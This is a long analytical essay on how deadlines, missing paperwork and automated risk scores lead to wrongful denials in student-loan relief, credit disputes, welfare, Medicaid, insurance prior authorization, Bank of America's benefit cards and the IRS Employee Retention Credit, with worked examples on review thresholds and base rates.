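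In the borrower-defense case, the Department did not do this in 2026, even with billions of dollars at stake. By October 2025 it had decided 54,000 applications from the last group and denied about half of them, a far lower rate than in 2020. It left most of the group's other applications undecided. This is some evidence that a favourable default does not always lead to a rush of denials. But the Department was under court supervision, had promised detailed reasons for each denial, and had already lost one settlement over form letters. An agency without those constraints might behave differently.

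The form letters of 2019 and 2020 are not evidence that a deadline causes hasty denials either, because the Department began sending them months before it agreed to the first settlement. They do show that an agency can comply with a deadline without properly assessing the claims. A favourable default has the same weakness if any letter marked "denied" counts as a decision. A refused borrower in the last group can ask for reconsideration, but the Project on Predatory Student Lending notes that the Department has no formal deadline for answering. The borrower would have received full relief if the Department had missed the original deadline, but the Department faces no consequence for leaving a reconsideration request unanswered.

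The government's main objection to the default was that it gave a "windfall" to people who might not deserve relief. The objection has some force, because nobody had established that these applicants were entitled to relief. If the undecided claims had resembled the first 54,000, roughly half would have failed. That estimate is rough because the Department may not have decided claims in random order, and a denial doesn't prove that a claim was bad. Some borrowers could also receive more than a successful claim would have given them. Many had combined loans from several schools into one, and the court ordered the Department to cancel the whole combined loan if it missed the deadline.

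The borrowers' lawyers, Ellis, Eisenbrey and colleagues (2026), replied in *Plaintiff-Appellees' Opposition Brief* that the Department had accepted these terms and that the borrowers' right to relief had become fixed when the deadlines passed. They also noted that 796 applicants from the last group had urged the court to approve the settlement because it held the Department to strict measures. The appeals court did not need to decide whether the right had become fixed, because the Department had not shown a change of circumstances.

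### Credit disputes and automated verification

A credit bureau that does not respond in time also loses the dispute, because it must delete a disputed item that it cannot verify. But it can keep the item by asking the lender that supplied it whether it is correct and treating a "yes" as verification. Bureaus send many of these questions through a shared electronic system that reduces the consumer's complaint to a short code. If the lender's software only checks the item against the record that produced it, the dispute can fail without anyone at either company weighing the consumer's evidence.

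The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has alleged much the same. In January 2025 it sued Experian, one of the three large credit bureaus, over what it called sham investigations. It alleged that Experian failed to pass on all the relevant information in consumers' disputes and accepted lenders' answers uncritically, even when they were improbable. Experian called the lawsuit meritless. The same month, the regulator ordered Equifax, another of the three, to pay $15 million over failures that included ignoring documents consumers had sent.

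The credit bureaus have also argued for years that credit-repair companies send them disputes in bulk, often about accurate items. The regulator's *Annual Report of Credit and Consumer Reporting Complaints* (2022) found that the three bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2 percent of the complaints it examined from 2021, compared with nearly 25 percent in 2019. Consumers made these complaints to the regulator, so they do not represent all disputes. The fall could reflect careless verification or many more unfounded complaints, and only checking the underlying files could distinguish the two.

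## Denials for missing papers and missed interviews

Benefits agencies also set deadlines for claimants to submit a payslip or attend an interview, and can issue a procedural denial when a claimant misses one. This happened to the student-loan borrowers who did not answer a notice asking them to resubmit. In some welfare and health programmes, most people who lose benefits lose them this way, and an agency that is behind with its work can itself cause claimants to miss their deadlines.

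### From request to closure

To check whether an applicant's income is below a limit, for example, the agency's software first searches records the agency can already access, such as employers' wage reports. If it finds no match, it sends a letter asking for a document or an interview and starts a timer. Nebraska's Medicaid agency gives people 30 days to return its forms, according to TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses*. When a document arrives, staff scan it, and a person or a program links it to a case and marks the request as met. If the timer runs out before the request is marked as met, the system closes the case and sends a notice.

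The same field is empty whether the claimant never sent a payslip, the payslip is in an unopened mailbag, or it was filed under someone else's case number. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unwinding Watch* counts denials as procedural both when the state lost someone's paperwork and when its request arrived too late to answer.

A small shortage of staff can produce many such cases. Suppose an office receives 1,000 documents a day and scans 900. After 90 days it has a backlog of 9,000 documents, or ten days' work. If claimants have 30 days to respond, any document that arrives after day 20 of that period will now reach the system after the deadline. Some of the affected claimants will call, appeal or apply again, which gives the same staff more work.

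Late notices also shorten the time people have to respond. Cheri Stollar, a therapist in Lincoln, Nebraska, received her Medicaid renewal notice in early November 2026 with less than a week to respond, and could not reach the agency by phone. Her renewal eventually went through, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

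Some of the best measurements of such a system's effects come from Indiana. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for Medicaid, food aid (SNAP) and cash aid for poor families with children (TANF). The governor, Mitch Daniels, had complained of errors, fraud and poor service in the old welfare offices.

In those offices, a caseworker had guided each family through the whole process. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) describe how about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, where they took tasks from a computerised queue. Applicants then spoke to a different person each time they called. Without steady help, families made more mistakes on their forms. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate in establishing eligibility, and the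 notices did not tell people what the mistake was.

IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so families had to resubmit documents the state already held on paper. Drawing on a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, Wu and Meyer report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. One missing document was enough for a denial. Call-centre workers had performance targets, and some fell so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their work look timely.

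Indiana later sued IBM. In its complaint, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who lost her benefits after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital, even though she had called to explain. State officials had kept the authority to make final eligibility decisions, but an official reviewing a file without its documents would have had little to assess.

The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted the expansion in January 2009, so Wu and Meyer could compare counties that had switched with those that had not. They subtracted the change in enrolment in the other counties from the change in the automated ones, which cancelled out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recession. They left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were too different from the rest. Food-aid enrolment in the two groups had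 moved in parallel for 18 years before the change.

A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in food aid, 24 percent in cash aid and 4 percent in Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences largely to renewals. Families on cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while people on Medicaid typically renewed once a year. Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 percent lower four years after the system ended.

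Economists sometimes defend paperwork as a filter because people who need help less may not bother with it. In Indiana, new applicants who dropped out did tend to be less needy. But existing recipients who dropped out tended to have lower past incomes, less education and more disability. Some of them may have been ineligible despite their need, though if the system had mainly removed ineligible people, better-off recipients would probably have dropped out first.

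### Missouri's interview line

Applicants for food aid in Missouri needed an interview, and many could not get one. The Pitch's *‘Broken system’* reports that the state usually made one automated call, which applicants often missed because they did not know when to expect it. They then had to go to an office or join the phone queue. The state automatically denied applications after 30 days without an interview, even if the applicant had tried to get through. KCUR (2024) reported that missed interviews accounted for about half of all food-aid denials in the state, and that the average wait on the interview line in late 2023 was over an hour.

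Mary Holmes, a 55-year-old from St. Louis, had no car or internet access, so she depended on the phone. On one call, a recording said that 468 people were ahead of her, according to KMOV's *Missouri sued after woman loses SNAP benefits due to long wait times* (2022). She and others sued the state in February 2022. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled that the state had broken federal food-aid and disability law. Judge M. Douglas Harpool wrote that denials for missed interviews were "not based on the applicant's eligibility but on the inadequacies of" the department's process.

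The court's *Order on remedies* (2025) required Missouri to propose a plan, with a timeline, for reducing call waits and denials based solely on a missed interview. A year after the ruling, Harpool found that the department had made "no progress", KCUR (2025) reported. The average wait on the interview line in March 2025 was 49 minutes and 37 seconds. That month the line had 50,488 "queue deflections" and 15,896 disconnections by callers, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*. The Center, which represented the plaintiffs, took the numbers from the state's reports. The deflections and disconnections are counts of calls, so one person may account for several.

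Calling repeatedly does not solve the problem. If, hypothetically, each call had a 40 percent chance of reaching an interviewer and each applicant could make three calls in the 30 days, about 22 percent of applicants (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would never get through and would lose their cases however strong their claims. The share would be higher if some applicants always had to call at the busiest hour, such as during a lunch break, because their calls would tend to fail together.

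### The Medicaid renewals of 2023–24

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept nearly everyone on Medicaid enrolled. When that requirement ended in spring 2023, states had to check the eligibility of tens of millions of people, a process called the "unwinding". In April 2023, 2.2 million people in 18 states were due for renewal. About a third lost coverage, and 79 percent of those losses were procedural, according to MMIT's *Managed Medicaid*. The National Urban League's *Six Months into Unwinding* put total losses at 10 million people and attributed more than 70 percent of them to paperwork.

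These early percentages may not hold for the whole period. Some states started with people they thought likely to be ineligible, as KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* explains. Backlogs also distorted the figures, because people who had returned their forms and were waiting for an answer did not yet count as renewed, though they were more likely than others to prove eligible.

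An error in automatic renewals gives firmer evidence that eligible people lost cover. States must try to renew each person from existing data before asking for any papers. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so the software has to check each member of a household separately. In 29 states and the District of Columbia, it checked the household as a whole. If a mother earned too much to qualify, the system might fail to renew her child, who still qualified, and send the family a form. The child could then lose cover if nobody returned the form, even though the state had no need to send it.

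The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, identified the problem in August 2023, months after the renewals began. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that it affected more than 100,000 people, according to Becker's *HHS Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*, and the government paused procedural terminations where the problem occurred. According to MACPAC's *State Reported Medicaid Unwinding Data Brief* (2024), states had to restore coverage for at least 500,000 people. GAO, Congress's auditor, cites a CMS figure of about 420,000 eligible people who lost coverage. On either count, this error explains only a small part of the procedural losses, but hundreds of thousands of people treated as non-responders should never have had to respond.

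Automation also helped people keep their coverage. Among those who stayed enrolled, the share whose coverage states renewed automatically rose from 51 percent in the first month to 70 percent in the twelfth, KFF found. With better rules and data, the same kind of software that closed cases over missing forms could renew coverage without requiring a form.

### Work requirements and six-monthly renewals

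A 2025 federal law will make states ask for proof of eligibility more often. From 1 January 2027, about 20 million low-income adults, mostly people covered by the 2010s Medicaid expansion, must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or a monthly income of at least $580. The law exempts several groups, including parents of children under 14 and "medically frail" people. States must also renew these adults' cover every six months instead of every twelve, starting with renewals scheduled on or after that date (Kozminski, 2026, *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations*).

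On 13 November 2026 CMS offered to let states delay denials and removals under the Medicaid work requirement until July, though they must still start checking compliance in January. States have until 11 December to choose. The offer does not cover denials on other grounds, such as income. Townhall's *CMS Gives States Six More Months Before Medicaid Work Requirements Are Enforced* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which CMS also urged states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, have promised to roll back the requirement, though the president could veto a repeal.

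Nebraska applied the work rule early, to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to renewals from July, and removed the first enrollees on 1 August. The Associated Press' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* reports that a few other states have also started early. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Montana planned to begin in July and Iowa in December. Georgia has had a similar requirement since 2023. Arkansas tried one in 2018, and 18,000 people lost cover within seven months, before a judge blocked it.

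Nebraska's figures run only to August. Under the work rule, the state denied 557 of 4,089 new applications (14 percent) and ended coverage at 533 of 7,280 renewals (7 percent). Of the people who lost existing coverage, 92 percent had not supplied information the state had asked for. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* reports that 43 lost it because they did not meet the work requirement itself. Another 4,434 applicants did not get coverage for "any other reason", and Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) notes that nobody outside the state government can tell whether paperwork stopped some of them.

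Procedural closures made up 53 percent of Nebraska's Medicaid terminations in September 2025, before the work rule took effect, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*. That figure is not directly comparable with the later 92 percent, because it covers all terminations in one month, while the later figure covers only losses under the work rule. State officials instead emphasize that 93 percent of enrollees kept their coverage and 86 percent of applicants met the rule or were exempt from it.

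One man's case suggests the harm a mistaken denial can do. Eli McCreary, of Omaha, was 64 and had recently been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured. A call-centre worker then told him he had not met the work requirement. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and could hardly walk. KFF Health News' *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that he cancelled a scan and waited another month to see a specialist. He seems a plausible candidate for the medical frailty exemption, and his case was clearly high-risk.

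Before the first removals, Drew Gonshorowski, then the state's Medicaid director, said staff would review any denial "multiple times before it goes out the door" (Tradeoffs, *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*, 2026). These reviews could catch a mistake if staff look for signs of an exemption in the person's medical claims, but repeating them doesn't help if staff only confirm that a form is missing. An eligibility worker in the state told Human Rights Watch (2026) that training was poor and the software wasn't ready, and added, "We just sometimes don't know what we're doing."

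Renewing people twice a year will increase the workload. Nebraska has about 70,000 people subject to the rule and can confirm about eight in ten from existing records. If that rate holds, annual renewals leave about 14,000 cases a year that need a form, a call or a caseworker, and six-monthly renewals leave about 28,000. The governor said in 2025 that he did not expect to add staff. After a health-centre association reported phone waits of up to two hours, officials said they were adding some.

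### What a data match can confirm

States must also try existing records first when they check whether someone meets the work rule. *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements*, from an association of state disability agencies, cites federal guidance that lists records states can use, including payroll data, Medicaid claims and records of college enrolment and job training. Wage records are the most useful. The income threshold of $580 equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so a state that can see someone's earnings does not need to count their hours. Of the 2,449 Nebraskans who renewed through work or a similar activity, 97 percent met the income threshold.

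Someone may qualify even if a data match fails to show it. Volunteering at a food bank leaves no wage record, and cash work may not leave one either. Someone with a new diagnosis may not yet have the medical claims that would reveal it. Several states still have to work out how to access some of the files they need, according to Ollstein and Cohen in *New Medicaid work requirements delayed*. The definition of medical frailty is also unsettled, because a federal court in Boston struck down the government's narrow version in October.

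The quality of the data match greatly affects the number of wrongful closures. Suppose a state has 10,000 enrollees, of whom 9,000 qualify. If it can confirm 8,000 of them from its data, it must write to the other 2,000, half of whom qualify. If three in ten do not reply, it closes 600 cases, 300 of them wrongly. If it can confirm 8,800 instead, it writes to 1,200 people and closes 360 cases, 60 of them wrongly. Wrongful closures fall by four-fifths with the same response rate.

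For now, Nebraska lets people claim an exemption by ticking a box under penalty of perjury. States can accept such declarations only until the end of 2027. After that, anyone whose exemption the data cannot confirm will have to send proof, and the agency will have to process it. Six states plan to use AI to process documents and match data, according to a KFF survey reported by CBS News. This could clear a scanning backlog, but if the software misreads a doctor's letter, the file may still lack the proof it needs.

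### Who the non-responders are

Agencies have good reasons to close some files. People who have moved away, found a job with insurance or started earning too much to qualify have little reason to return a form. Jeremy Brunssen, Nebraska's interim Medicaid director, said that some of those who did not respond may have considered themselves ineligible, while others were unsure how to reply. States often pay private health plans a monthly fee for each Medicaid enrollee, so keeping a file open for someone who has left costs money each month. An agency also needs a way to close a case when the claimant never answers.

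People on both sides tend to treat a procedural closure as evidence of whether someone was entitled to benefits. The Georgetown centre wrote that most of the Nebraskans who lost cover did so because of red tape, rather than because they were neither working nor exempt. The National Urban League treated everyone who lost Medicaid over paperwork as possibly still eligible. Some of them surely were, but we can't work out how many from the share of closures that were procedural.

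Some evidence of wrongful denials comes from people who return. After a procedural termination, Medicaid enrollees have 90 days to send the missing information and have their case reconsidered. If the documents show that someone qualified on the day the case closed, the denial was wrongful. Someone who returns after losing a job a month later may not have qualified on that day. Counting returns also misses eligible people who gave up or never learned they had lost coverage. Gonshorowski called appeals the "ultimate bellwether" of whether a state had got its process right, but appeals miss the same people.

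Call logs and post-room records can show who caused a missing paper or missed interview. An agency can check whether a claimant who "failed to respond" had called six times, or whether a document arrived before the deadline but was scanned after it. It can also compare closed cases with later wage and insurance records, which would identify many of the people who had found other cover.

The most direct method is to pick closed cases at random and finish assessing them, contacting the people if necessary. Nebraska had about 490 procedural losses at renewal by the end of August. As a hypothetical example, if staff investigated 100 of them and found that 40 had been entitled, the true share of all 490 would probably lie between 31 and 49 percent, or roughly 150 to 240 people. Nebraska has published no such check. State officials promised an online dashboard of performance figures in the summer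 of 2026, but it had not appeared by mid-November.

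## How software sorts cases and when a risk score becomes a denial

A claim with all the required documents can still be denied because of its risk score. Many systems can approve a complete claim, send it to a person or deny it. Two thresholds on the score are enough to sort claims into these three groups. If the score runs from 0 to 100, an agency might approve every claim below 20, deny every claim above 90 and have someone read the rest.

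In June 2024 the US tax agency, the IRS, sorted about a million claims for a pandemic tax credit in much this way. Anderson reported in *IRS says ‘vast majority’ of 1 million pandemic-era credit claims* that between 10 and 20 percent showed "clear signs of being erroneous" and another 60 to 70 percent showed "an unacceptable risk" of being improper. The IRS (2024) announced that it was denying the highest-risk claims, would begin processing more low-risk ones and would keep scrutinising the others.

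### Where the thresholds go

An institution could set its thresholds by comparing the cost of reading a claim with the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the claimant is not entitled, c the cost of a review, A the cost of a wrongful approval and D the cost of a wrongful denial. To keep things simple, suppose that a review always finds the right answer. Approving a claim unread costs p × A on average, so it is cheaper than a review when:

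p < c / A

Denying a claim unread costs (1 − p) × D on average, so it is cheaper than a review when:

p > 1 − c / D

A person should read the claims that fall between the two thresholds. The cost of a review includes the delay it causes for everyone else in the queue, so the cost rises in a surge and both thresholds move closer together. In this invented example, a review costs $50 in an ordinary week and $200 in a surge, and a wrongful approval costs $1,000.

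| Cost the institution assigns to a wrongful denial | Range of p that a person reads, ordinary week | Range of p that a person reads, surge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% to 99.75% | 20% to 99% |
| $1,000 | 5% to 95% | 20% to 80% |
| $250 | 5% to 80% | none |

The $250 might be what an agency expects to lose on appeals if it counts only its own costs. If it uses that figure in a surge, its two thresholds meet at 20 percent, and the software denies people with an almost 80 percent chance of being entitled. The $20,000 is closer to what a wrongful denial costs a family that loses its home. An agency that uses that figure should deny almost no cases without having a person read them, even in a surge.

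The formulas require a probability, and a risk score may not be one. A score of 90 could mean that 90 percent of such claims are bad, or only that the claim looks worse than 90 percent of the others. The score may also measure something other than entitlement, such as resemblance to past frauds. An agency can check what its scores mean by investigating a sample of high-scoring claims.

### Approve-only automation in practice

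Approve-only automation has no upper threshold. MACPAC cites public information that most health plans, not just those it interviewed, use this design. The plans it interviewed used automation more often for imaging, medical equipment, dental care and drugs. Such requests plausibly suit software because many depend on a few facts it can check.

Interviewees told MACPAC that programs that categorise electronic requests and send them for approval or review had been in use for much longer than other kinds of automation. AI tools are still at an early stage in Medicaid prior authorization, and they are less common where the state pays providers directly than in managed care.

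The design must also cover partial approvals. If a doctor requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves 10, it has refused the other 10. A plan that counted this as an approval could truthfully report that its software had never rejected a request outright. MACPAC classes both complete refusals and authorisations for less than the provider requested as adverse decisions, and recommends that a qualified person make them.

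Outsiders can rarely check whether a plan's system is approve-only. No federal rule requires states to ask Medicaid plans whether they use automation in prior authorization, and no one MACPAC interviewed reported routinely monitoring it. States may notice automation only if denial rates change visibly. They must hire outside organisations to review their plans' performance, but federal guidance does not require those reviewers to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate.

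During a surge, this design can lead to many wrongful decisions. When claims doubled, the invented benefits agency from earlier had 6,400 a week to review but could properly review only 3,600. To stay within its capacity, it could raise the lower threshold and approve the 2,800 lowest-scoring claims unread. If nine in ten of them are valid, it would wrongly approve 280 claims a week. An agency with an upper threshold could instead lower it and deny the 2,800 highest-scoring claims. If half of those are valid, it would wrongly deny 1,400 a week.

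Under approve-only automation, the software cannot issue denials. The agency can still let the queue grow, or push its reviewers to sign denials faster than they can read the cases, which would leave those denials reviewed in name only.

### The claim that AI never denies care

UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that artificial intelligence does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have also said that they never use AI to deny claims or care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* contrasts these statements with the view of Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors. Sutter accepts that the insurers' claim is technically true but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". If only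 a person can deny a request, the requests at risk of denial are those that the software does not approve.

Software that never denies a request can still make wrongful denials more likely for some patients. Suppose two groups of patients are all entitled to the care they request, and reviewers wrongly deny 5 percent of the valid requests they read. The software approves 90 percent of requests from the first group, whose records are complete, and 40 percent from the second, whose records are thin. Reviewers read the remaining 10 percent and 60 percent, so they wrongly deny 0.5 percent of all the first group's requests and 3 percent of the second's. The software's sorting has made a wrongful denial six times as likely for patients with thin records.

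Medicaid patients could well be in the second group. A state representative told MACPAC that they may have less of a "digital footprint", such as electronic health records, than other people. A provider representative warned that data from commercial insurance do not reflect the patients and services that Medicaid covers.

The same calculation also partly supports the insurers. If people reviewed every request and made mistakes at the same 5 percent rate, both groups would face a wrongful denial rate of 5 percent. Approve-only software lowers that rate for both groups, though much more for one than for the other.

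That result depends on reviewers treating a referred request as they would any other. A reviewer who knows that the software has already removed the easy cases may expect to find problems in the rest. If this raises the reviewer's error rate on valid requests from 5 to 10 percent, the second group's wrongful denial rate becomes 6 percent, and those patients would have been better off without the software. They would break even at an error rate of about 8.3 percent.

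Some of that wariness may be justified, because a referral by a good tool is evidence about the request. But suppose the software referred a request because the file contained no recent scan. A reviewer who becomes suspicious because of the referral, and then more suspicious on finding no scan, has counted the same gap against the patient twice.

Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates for each type of service, with separate figures for requests that their software refers to clinicians and requests that it does not. These figures would help show whether referral changes the outcome for similar patients. She said she was not suggesting that doctors are biased. Her employer has a stake in the argument because it works for providers and is automating radiology requests with a national insurer.

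The limited evidence available comes from outside Medicaid. MACPAC cites a Senate subcommittee's finding that one Medicare Advantage plan's denial rate for post-acute care (the care patients need after leaving the hospital) rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase coincided with the plan's automation projects, but this does not establish that automation caused it, and 2020 was an unusual year for hospitals.

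### An accurate flag and the people it catches

Fraud teams often use scores to decide which claims to check. A score can be very good for this and still be a poor reason to deny a claim, because the chance that a high-scoring claim is fraudulent depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 5 percent of the claims are fraudulent. Assume for simplicity that every honest claimant is entitled to the benefit. If software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones, it flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 4,750 honest ones. About 51 percent of the people flagged are therefore entitled to the benefit, even though the software classifies about 95 percent of all claims correctly.

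The flag helps investigators find fraud, because checking claims at random finds it in one of every 20, while checking flagged claims finds it in almost one of every two. But checking all 9,250 flagged claims at 20 minutes each would take the invented agency's reviewers about two and a half weeks of full-time work. If the agency skips the checks in a surge and denies every flagged claim, it refuses 4,750 people who were entitled, even though the flag is as accurate as before.

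In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of fraudulent claims the flag catches and f the share of honest claims it catches by mistake:

honest share of flagged claims = f × (1 − b) / (f × (1 − b) + d × b)

With the same flag and a base rate of 1 percent, 85 percent of flagged claims are honest. At 30 percent, the share falls to 11 percent, but 3,500 honest people are still flagged. A surge in claims can raise the base rate if it comes from organised fraud, or lower it if mass layoffs bring in many honest people. A threshold that worked last year may therefore work badly now, and an agency that has stopped checking flagged claims cannot quickly tell.

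### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 states, including California, to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid debit cards. When cardholders reported transactions they had not authorised, federal law required the bank to investigate. Until September 2020, the bank could compare the place of the transaction with where the cardholder lived or usually spent money, look at footage from a cash machine, or contact the cardholder, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

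Reports surged over the summer of 2020. On 28 September the bank began running every such report through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud, which the order does not list. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically found that no error had occurred and took none of the earlier steps. It also treated the cardholder who had reported the theft as a suspect and froze the account, which cut off existing benefits and blocked new payments.

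In an internal presentation that month, the bank reasoned that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank therefore recognised that a filter match did not establish fraud, but it denied the reports anyway. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong.

A rule that flags anyone who matches at least one of three indicators also catches more honest people than each indicator does alone. If three unrelated indicators each matched 3 percent of honest cardholders, about 8.7 percent (1 − 0.97³) would match at least one. The 3 percent figure is invented, and the total would be lower if the indicators tended to match the same people.

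A bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, but the law allows it 45 days, or 90 for some transactions, if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime. This provisional approval would have given Bank of America more time to investigate, at the risk of paying out money it could not recover. According to the order, the bank sometimes missed the 10-day deadline without giving the credit on time.

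The bank relied on the filter alone until 8 June 2021. By then, it had used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from people whom the order defines as wrongly denied. The order does not include a total for flagged reports, so the filter's error rate is unknown. Some people whose accounts the bank froze went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

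Soon after introducing the filter, the bank also applied it to old cases and reversed permanent credits for more than 11,000 reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid. This is especially hard to defend because fraud should have been less common among these reports than among new ones, so a larger share of the people it flagged were probably honest. If only 1 percent of the reports had been fraudulent, the flag in the earlier example would have been wrong 85 percent of the time.

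Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity again to the state's unemployment agency. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1 percent of calls. Until March 2021 the bank let people skip this step only if a complaint of particular hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

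From 18 March 2021 the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank itself. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and ordered it to compensate people it had wrongly denied. The order also bars the bank from rejecting these reports or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it a further $125 million, according to JD Supra. The CFPB described the filter as "a simple set of flags", so the harm did not require a sophisticated model.

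### The Employee Retention Credit

In 2024, the IRS sorted claims for the Employee Retention Credit, which Congress created in March 2020 for employers that kept paying their staff during the pandemic. The credit was worth up to $21,000 per employee for 2021, and promoters persuaded many businesses to claim it whether or not they qualified.

The IRS first responded to the surge by approving claims faster. It changed its policy on examining claims before paying them, which amounted to raising the lower of the two thresholds. The Treasury's inspector general for tax estimated that the change led to $2 billion in erroneous payments for 2020 and 2021, according to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*. The inspector general suggested that the IRS consider reviewing nearly 185,000 claims.

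On 14 September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new Employee Retention Credit claims and turned to a risk-scoring model to separate good claims from bad. It said that many claims were probably ineligible, and that some tax professionals were seeing recent batches in which 95 percent or more were. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, objected in *Employee Retention Credit* (2024) that this anecdote may have falsely suggested that 95 percent of all waiting claims were fraudulent. Many claims predated those batches, and a business can misread a complicated rule without committing fraud.

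In an early wave of letters, the IRS refused the claims of more than 20,000 taxpayers because the business had not existed, or had not had paid employees, in the period the credit covered (Journal of Accountancy, *ERC disallowance letters sent to 20K+ taxpayers*). Either fact rules out the credit if the records are right. The next wave, about 28,000 denials in the summer of 2024, had a weaker basis. The IRS sent them after running claims through its model but, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, before anyone there had asked for documents, "laid eyes on the case" or considered its facts.

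In an ordinary field audit, an examiner looks at the taxpayer's evidence before the IRS denies a claim. The agency selected 2,300 claims for such audits in the 2024 fiscal year, and another 1,375 for a shorter audit by letter. It denied more than seven times as many claims by risk score as it selected for both kinds of audit combined.

### What the IRS could see

A model could not determine eligibility for this credit from the claim form. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026) explains that most employers qualified in one of two ways. One was that a government order had at least partly suspended their business. These orders varied by state, county and industry, and no central list of them existed, so the IRS relied on assumptions. For example, it assumed that most shutdown orders had ended by the third quarter of 2021, but a business under a later local order could be an exception.

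The other way to qualify was a large fall in gross receipts (a business's total income before costs) compared with the same quarter of 2019. The IRS had not required employers to report the size of the fall and could not easily confirm it without an examination, so it looked at annual income tax data instead.

A bad quarter may not show in an annual figure. A restaurant might have taken in $100,000 in every quarter of 2019, then $100,000, $40,000, $90,000 and $110,000 in the quarters of 2020. Its receipts for the year would have fallen by only 15 percent, but its second-quarter receipts would have fallen by 60 percent, more than the 50 percent the law required. The owner could prove this in minutes with monthly accounts, but only if someone asked to see them.

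Paper filing made the data worse. About 86 percent of claims came on amended returns, which employers could file only on paper until mid-2024, and staff had to type the details into IRS systems by hand.

### How many of the 28,000 denials were wrong

In August 2024 the IRS (2024) said that errors seemed "relatively isolated" and that more than 90 percent of the notices were valid. On that estimate, up to about 2,800 were not. This was an early figure from the agency that had sent the notices. Taxpayers and their advisers told the Taxpayer Advocate Service about several kinds of mistake, including claims wrongly treated as late. Complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate either, because people with bad claims have less reason to complain about a correct notice.

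The IRS's estimate is plausible because the agency probably faced a much higher base rate of improper claims than a typical benefits agency does. With the flag from the earlier example, about 5 percent of flagged claims would have been valid if half of all claims were improper, and only 0.3 percent if 95 percent were improper. Even an error rate that sounds low can leave thousands of businesses wrongly denied without anyone having reviewed their claims.

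An official from the IRS appeals office told a conference that the division responsible for small businesses considered its selection algorithms "so good that they don't want to compromise". The Taxpayer Advocate Service found this confidence surprising, given the complaints about the notices. The confidence mattered because the division also controlled access to a mediation process that might have settled disputed claims.

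### A denial first and a review afterwards

When taxpayers challenged these notices, IRS employees had to start reviewing evidence after the denial, a new procedure that the Taxpayer Advocate Service calls a "reverse audit". The IRS appeals office cannot consider documents that an examiner has not already seen, and no examiner had seen any.

The order of the two steps matters because a notice of disallowance starts a two-year period in which the taxpayer can sue and the IRS can pay. After that, any refund is legally erroneous unless both sides have signed an extension. An appeal can take five months or more just to reach a first conference, so if the review is slow, a business could win its appeal too late to be paid.

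The Taxpayer Advocate Service proposed that the IRS first send a letter telling the business that it was inclined to deny the claim and asking for evidence. The IRS would issue a formal denial only if the business did not reply or if reviewers rejected its case. The scores would still select the same 28,000 claims, but for checking rather than denial. The IRS would need staff to read the replies, though it had to review replies to the denials anyway.

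Leaving claims undecided also harmed businesses. Some closed or took out loans while they waited. About 1.2 million claims were still waiting in October 2024, and the average processing time that year was 381 days, compared with less than 120 in each of the previous three years. The Taxpayer Advocate Service accepted that a temporary pause had been reasonable, but not an indefinite one.

In July 2025, Congress passed a law that denied pending claims for the third and fourth quarters of 2021 if employers had filed them after 31 January 2024. Nobody needed to assess the merits of these claims, because the law removed the entitlement even for employers who had met the original conditions.

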